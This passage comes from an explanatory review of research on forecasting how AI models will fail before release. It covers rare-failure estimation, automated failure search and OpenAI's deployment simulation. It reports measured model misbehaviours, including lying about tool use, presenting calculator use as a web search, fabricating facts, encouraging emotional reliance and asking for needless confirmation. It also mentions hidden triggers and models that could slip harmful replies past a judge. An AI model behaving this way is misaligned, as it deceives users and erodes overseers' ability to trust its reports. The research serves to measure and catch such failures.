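| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the test networks had the same settings as networks with known behaviour, the settings alone gave the best forecast. When the researchers held out a combination of depth and weight decay, the forecast from settings was hardly better than guessing, but attention patterns inside the networks still helped.

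The general statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is, did slightly better than the pattern the researchers could interpret. Understanding the pattern therefore gave no advantage in accuracy, but it did suggest what to look for without training a predictor.

They found a similar result in 79 networks trained to turn statements into questions. A network that has learned the grammar turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". An attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which rule a network would follow. Disabling the components that produced the pattern barely changed the networks' behaviour, so here too the pattern helped predict the behaviour but didn't cause it.

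In both tasks the researchers knew which two rules to expect and had designed the new inputs to distinguish them. Even so, 18 of the one-layer bracket networks followed an unexpected third rule on the new strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks didn't follow this rule on familiar strings, where it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. Someone studying a commercial model would rarely have a complete list of the rules it might have learned, or hundreds of similar models to compare it with.

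### Geometry as a warning sign

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in image classifiers, much as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood how the two were connected. They used only activations on familiar images to forecast how useful a network would be for new categories.

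The images in each category form a cloud of points in the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The researchers describe these clouds with a formula for the number of dimensions needed to separate the categories with flat boundaries:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of categories. D, the effective dimension, measures how many directions the clouds spread in, and R measures how widely they spread. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for telling categories apart. Ψ, the utility, is between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the clouds more than necessary.

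A low D makes familiar categories easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it predicted worse performance on unfamiliar ones. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different training settings. All were at least 88% accurate on new images from the familiar categories. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activations to recognise the categories in other datasets. Networks with a low D and a low Ψ consistently did worse, while accuracy on familiar categories predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. These networks may have overspecialised. For example, a network that recognises cows partly by the grass behind them has learned less that would help it recognise anything else.

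They then applied the markers to 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that was more accurate on ImageNet. Where D and Ψ gave a clear result, it nearly always favoured the older weights. The researchers compared the two versions on nine other datasets, and the forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

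The second figure makes the markers look better than they are. An accuracy of 37% on a choice between two options is worse than guessing, so the opposite rule would do well. In the published results for the same 126 comparisons, always choosing the older weights would have been right 67% of the time. A forecaster wouldn't have known this rule in advance, but the markers were only about six percentage points more accurate than it. For the two largest vision transformers, the markers were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

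The markers did not work for every kind of change. When the categories stayed the same but the images were noisy, pixelated or brighter, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, which agrees with the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues found. All of these experiments used images, and the markers predict which of two networks will adapt better, not which images a network will get wrong.

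### Forecasting a score from a written description

A description of a task may be enough to estimate how hard it is. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each result, a language model described the task, the data and the scoring, without the benchmark's name or any results. Other models then used the description to predict the score, from 0 to 100.

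GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Always predicting the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions in a small pilot, with an average error of 19.6 points. Predicting the average score for the same items gave an error of 21.7.

GPT-5 may have seen some of the results in training, so the researchers also collected 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's average error on these results was 15.0 points, about the same as before. With web search it was 14.1, and on the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 had more than 50% confidence it was 9.3.

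An error of 15 points is too large for a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough, but it may be acceptable for deciding what to test first. When Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same benchmark, GPT-5 picked the harder subset much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart.

They also read the 100 worst predictions of accuracy. In 35, it was unclear what score random guessing would give, and 27 concerned tasks with several dependent steps. In 34 cases the predictor relied too heavily on the guessing rate, and in 32 it underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps. In another 22, it assumed that a model's general ability would carry over to the task.

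Lu and colleagues designed their score for multi-step tasks, where these errors occurred. Activations might therefore help most where descriptions are least informative, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

The descriptions came from finished papers, which usually contain more detail than an early plan for a test. The predictions also covered only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how well the approach works for today's models. A practical advantage of the approach is that it needs no access to the target model.

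### Searching for failures by running the model

A forecaster who can run the model cheaply may prefer to search for failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automated this search for questions with checkable answers.

1. Start with questions from an existing benchmark.
2. Choose a question to build on, and have a second language model write a new one. It either moves to a different topic or makes a small change to the chosen question.
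3. Use web search or a short program to establish the right answer.
4. Run the target model, record whether it fails, and repeat.
5. Group similar failures, then have a language model describe what each group has in common. Show it some similar questions that the target model answered correctly, so that the description isn't too broad.

The choice in step 2 balances questions that have led to many failures against questions that the search has hardly explored. Each question's score is the share of its follow-up questions that the model failed, plus a bonus of β√(ln M / m), where m is the question's number of follow-ups so far, M is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much to explore.

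Suppose M is 20 and β is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 follow-ups scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and a question with 1 failure in 2 scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The search therefore tries the second question next, although its failure rate is lower.

ProbeLLM tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced a failure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. Each test case cost less than ten cents. The search also found more varied failures than the original benchmarks did. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found ten groups of failures, compared with four from the benchmarks.

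These percentages measure how productive the search is, not how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search deliberately looks for failures. The groups are also incomplete, since between 32% and 51% of the failures for the five models with published figures were noise that didn't fit a group.

A search of this kind produces a forecast only when someone uses its results to predict new failures. The description of a group implies that the model will fail on other questions that match it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) takes this further for AI agents by using explanations of observed failures to design new tests that a computer can run. If the agent fails the new tests as expected, the forecast based on the explanation was correct, and making it required no access to the model's internals.

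### What a fair contest would need

Researchers who study internals have begun to accept the same standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict what happens under new conditions, and that researchers could use such predictions to design harder tests for a particular model. But the experiments that use activations and those that don't differ in their models, tasks and measures of success, so their results can't show which approach is better.

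A direct comparison could use the company's 10,000 combinations. Each method would rank them for the same model before anyone translated a question. The organisers would then translate the top 500 from each list, along with a random 500, and count the failures. The random sample would give the failure rate that every method has to beat.

The black-box forecaster should be as strong as possible. It could use the model's confidence on the English questions, its past accuracy in each language and on each topic, demand profiles of the questions, and a leading language model's predictions of which combinations are hard. The most informative result would be how many more failures the forecaster finds when the interference score is added to these inputs.

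Both sides should also have the same number of graded examples for choosing their settings, such as which layer to read. Those examples should leave out some languages and topics, because Li and colleagues' results show how easily a method can do well on familiar cases and fail on new ones.

Finally, the contest should take cost into account. At ten cents each, a program could write, run and check all 10,000 combinations for about $1,000, so a forecast would save little. It would save much more if a professional translator and a pharmacist had to grade each answer. In that case, researchers could also combine the two approaches by using the interference score to choose where an automated search begins. Starting half of the searches from high-interference combinations and half from random ones would show whether using the activations reduces the cost of finding each failure.

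## Theory and experiments on failures too rare to sample

A search can find failures without revealing how often users will encounter them. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this either when the failures are rare, since a test of n inputs with no failures only puts the rate below about 3/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem low probability estimation. Take a model M, a specified distribution D of inputs, and a property C that each output either has or lacks. The task is to estimate

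Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. In 100,000 runs, for example, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion) and a probability of 10⁻²⁰ will almost always give the same result, no failures at all.

Such small probabilities matter for a large service. Wu and Hilton add that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common, especially if someone is looking for inputs that cause it.

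Chance can enter through the model's replies as well as through the inputs, so a forecast for a real service has to cover both.

### Extrapolating from near misses

If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly show a refusal, but the request is still riskier than one the model always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of test queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

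1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which says that the largest of many random numbers usually follows one of three kinds of distribution. The line is correct for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow it, partly by analogy with the steady gains that language models make from more training.

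On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor, which is one half in this invented example.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

If the developer had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But 100,000 queries should include one that produces a failure in 10% of its replies.

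The line also gives the share of queries above any chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a failure. With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, it is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. They mostly measured the probability that a query would elicit one specific harmful sentence, because this takes only one pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

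The next table covers a wider range of test sizes. It gives the factor by which forecasts were typically wrong, both for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a level of risk | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 330 |

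These are averages on a logarithmic scale, and a few very bad forecasts raise them. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The line's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

Checking for a single target sentence misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They also forecast the highest probability, across many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), that a model would choose a misaligned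 answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. Where no system prompt in the test had reached 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The forecasts don't identify which system prompts will cause the behaviour.

### What breaks the extrapolation

A line fitted to ten data points is noisy, so a different sample of test queries can give a very different forecast. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where a straight line fits. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but a popular service handles billions of queries.

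A greater danger is that the test misses a separate kind of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of including none, in which case its ten highest scores would carry no information about the trigger. In the invented example, the developer would still forecast a highest elicitation probability of 10% among 100,000 queries, although about two of them would cause a failure every time.

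Jones and colleagues did not test the method on deployment queries that differ in kind from the test queries, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method is therefore best suited to a developer who can test on recent traffic and expects future traffic to be similar.

### Importance sampling

The method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability takes many replies. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing samples from a different distribution in which the failure is more common. To correct for the change, each failure x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one.

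Suppose the pharmacist's model opens 99.9% of its replies to a certain question with a warning and never gives a dangerous dose in those. The other 0.1% have no warning, and a tenth of them give a dangerous dose. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary replies would have a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Now suppose a tester alters the model so that it omits the warning half the time but otherwise behaves as before. About 500 of 1,000 replies will have no warning, and about 50 of those will give a dangerous dose. Each of these 50 was 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 times as likely under the original model, so the original model's estimated rate of dangerous doses is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 replies to be equally precise.

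The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model produces some of those failures less often. Suppose the original model also gives a dangerous dose in French once in 10,000 replies, while the altered model does so once in a million. A test of 1,000 replies will almost certainly include no French failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. About one test in a thousand will include a French failure, which counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate to about 10%.

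### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from an altered version of the model, which they make by steering, meaning that they add a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it generates text.

1. Collect safe and unsafe examples, and average the model's activations on each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector.
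2. Add the vector to the activations to make harmful replies more likely.
3. Keep the steered model close to the original, either by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
4. Use a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of the steering and the other settings.
5. Sample replies from the steered model, have another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful reply by p(x)/q(x).

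They first measured how much a single test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply when the model always chose the most likely token, and the share that produced at least one harmful reply among 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

| Model | Most likely reply | Any of 10,000 replies |
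|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these replies. If it mistook one harmless reply in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful reply even if none did. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

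By sampling from the steered model, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method also worked for false statements and for flattery in answer to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of replies needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

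They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹². A figure that low might be right, or it might be too low because the steered model didn't produce some type of failure, like the French replies in the example.

An estimate of how likely a model is to fail on one request can be almost useless for a slightly reworded version. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

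They therefore estimated the risk for a whole population of requests. If 1% of the tested requests exceed some level of risk, the chance that at least one of the next 100 will exceed it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. They used this method on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting entirely new requests would be a harder test.

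This is a white-box method, but it doesn't explain why the model fails. The steering vector makes failures more common, and the weights in the formula correct for its effect whether or not anyone knows why the vector works. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only output probabilities and the ability to choose how a reply begins. They also warn that a capable misaligned model could write harmful replies that the judge misses, and more efficient sampling would not correct that.

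Liu and colleagues use activations to guide a set of weighted samples towards the rare outcome. For one short prompt, their estimates of a probability near 1 in 10,000 ranged from about 0.5 to 1.3 in 10,000 depending on which activations they used, so choosing the wrong layer could make the forecast less reliable.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs no access to the model's weights or output probabilities. It works for failures that vary in severity, such as replies that are far too long.

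Suppose a developer wants to know how often a prompt produces a reply of more than 8,000 tokens. The developer first tests 100 random prompts, and the ten longest replies all exceed 1,000 tokens. The developer then makes small random changes to those ten prompts until there are 100 prompts with replies over 1,000 tokens. The ten longest replies in this second set exceed 2,500 tokens. The developer repeats the process from those ten prompts, and the ten longest replies in the third set exceed 5,000. In the fourth set, 20 of the 100 prompts produce more than 8,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The changes follow a rule (a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo) that keeps each later set representative of the prompts in the original distribution whose replies exceed that set's threshold.

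Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found severe cases in every model and could estimate the probability of such cases with as few as 200 runs.

These probabilities don't describe ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues turned random numbers into strings of tokens using another model's vocabulary, to get a distribution they could sample and modify precisely. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

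The method also depends on warning signs to guide the search. A 5,000-token reply suggests that similar prompts might produce 8,000 tokens, but the model with the hidden coding flaw may give no partly insecure replies that point towards its trigger.

### Search against extrapolation

In 2024, Wu and Hilton ran an early comparison between searching for rare inputs and extrapolating from activations. They used small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token.

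The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs of each kind to estimate the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs. Ordinary sampling would usually not produce the selected token even once in that many runs. Even the estimates from the larger sample are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

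Two of the methods used importance sampling. They used gradients to find input changes that would make the target token more likely, then sampled those inputs more often and corrected for the oversampling. The method that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models. The other, which changed one token at a time and took the rest of the input into account, did better on the larger ones.

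The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and uses that distribution to estimate how often the rare event would occur. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, producing about 4.3 billion artificial runs from 65,536 real ones.

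Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. All four beat ordinary sampling, though the bell curve method only barely. The importance sampling methods used the model's internals, because computing gradients requires the weights, but they did not show how the model produced the rare token.

Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. But anyone who knows what the function does can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running it.

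### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since built its research around a more general claim, the matching sampling principle, which it set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The principle holds that for any network design, there is an algorithm that can estimate a network's average output from its weights and a short explanation of their structure. It should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. More precisely, in the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, the algorithm's average squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output.

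The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". The term has no formal definition, but the central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic one would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the prediction of 0 for all the others, unless there was an explanation for why they should be 1 too.

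An explanation of how a failure happens can reduce the sampling needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

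The principle is a conjecture. The main argument for it is that a surprising average must have a cause. If a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 slightly less than half the time, perhaps only ten of the bits matter. An algorithm given this fact can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits instead of sampling from the full set of inputs. An early version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. The current version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

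The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, because an algorithm will use it. It may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. If the principle is right, developers might one day forecast rare failures from a model's internals without anyone understanding those internals.

### Estimating an average without running the network

In May 2026 the Center's researchers proved a version of the claim for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which repeatedly take weighted sums of their inputs and apply a simple function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve.

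Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of activations through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

One example is a tiny network with two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network applies ReLU to both inputs, subtracts the second result from the first, and applies ReLU again.

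1. After the first ReLU, each value has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. These follow from a formula, with no sampling.
2. The difference between the two values has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68.
3. If the difference followed a bell curve, its average after the second ReLU would be 0.33.
4. It doesn't quite follow one. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31. The exact answer is 0.28.

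The approximation is crude here because the difference combines only two values. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of values, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in each layer and K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks.

One run of such a network takes about n² operations. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an average squared error of ε², so it takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof treats the number of layers as fixed, requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n², and covers networks that use polynomial activations instead of ReLU.

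The experiments did use ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

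Cumulant propagation's advantage grew as events became rarer. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it would. They used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, and that many runs can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that limit, and it remained the best method tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the limit.

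### From random networks to trained ones

The method works on random, untrained networks, which do nothing useful, because their low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. This stops being true with training, which can make particular high-order cumulants important. A network has far too many of these to track them all, so the Alignment Research Center expects to need an explanation of which ones to follow, updated at each step of training.

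The problem may have appeared in an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained a small network to imitate a random one, using estimates from cumulant propagation instead of sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less accurate as the small network stopped being random.

The 2025 post reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an Alignment Research Center researcher, says the team did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of turning learned structure into better estimates. The Center has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods, but the contest uses random networks rather than trained ones.

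Language models also differ from these networks in that they have dozens of layers, use attention, and take messages from people as inputs, which no simple formula describes. The Alignment Research Center accepts that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask for help with homework, so it plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. Its reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped users' questions for that purpose. The Center has spent little time on this part of the plan.

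Reading the finished weights may not be enough either. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, white-box access would have no advantage over black-box access. The Center therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training, which an outside auditor who received only the final weights couldn't do.

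In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director gives the research about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the team's work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that a network's behaviour always has an explanation, but less likely than not that finding one is about as easy as training the network. According to the post, running GPT-5.6 is enough to measure how often it solves simple mathematical problems, but nobody can yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works, even though such successes are common.

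## Records from deployment: forecasts checked after release

If a developer records a forecast of how often a failure will occur before releasing a model, anyone with access to the real conversations can later count how often it did. This tests the forecast on what users actually sent, whereas a benchmark can't show whether its inputs resemble those. It also covers conditions that benchmarks often leave out, such as live web searches and changes in what users ask for when a new model arrives.

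### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts using a method they call deployment simulation.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
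3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of tracked behaviours.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies with a behaviour is its forecast rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, then asked whether it had checked the current prices. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that point but has GPT-5.4 answer the second question. If GPT-5.4 claims to have looked up prices when it hasn't, the grader records a lie about tools, so an old conversation can reveal a failure that the old model didn't have.

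This is a black-box method, but the graders read the model's full written reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour, and outsiders can't see that reasoning.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

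For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine mostly concerned dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

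### Forecast and actual rates

The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
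| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, one of its best forecasts. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

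Across all 60 forecasts for the three newer models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used unchanged as forecasts.

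The simulation was more clearly useful for predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which reuse conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over the three releases, and 13 of the 27 changes in rate were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts for seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

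The direction of a change is easier to predict than the exact rate because the forecaster can compare simulations of the old and new models, and any bias they share largely cancels out. For hate, both simulated rates were too low but correctly showed an increase. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real one rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

### A strong simple rival

The study's main registered test compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It scored each forecast by

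loss = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies with the behaviour among N sampled replies. The loss is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. At such low rates, it gives much more weight to common behaviours. Forecasting half the true rate costs about 20 times as much for a behaviour in 200 replies per 100,000 as for one in 10.

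The simulation had a lower loss than the simple assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no evidence that it was better overall. A few common behaviours largely decided the result. The simulation had its largest advantage on lying about tools and a disadvantage of about the same size on fabricated facts, where its forecast was less than half the true rate. Without fabricated facts, its average loss would have been lower than the simple assumption's.

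The simulation came closer than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that moved less. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which rates will move.

The simulation's estimates also beat those based on difficult prompts for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. The average difference was barely statistically significant, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the results.

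### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so the audit would have alerted OpenAI before the real release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, and this one was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence of how well the audit would find others.

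Researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. Assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, they conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, which would be about 20 cases in a sample of that size.

Predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do it was much harder. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

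### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. Once the new model is in use, researchers can tell these two causes apart by repeating the simulation with the new model's own conversations.

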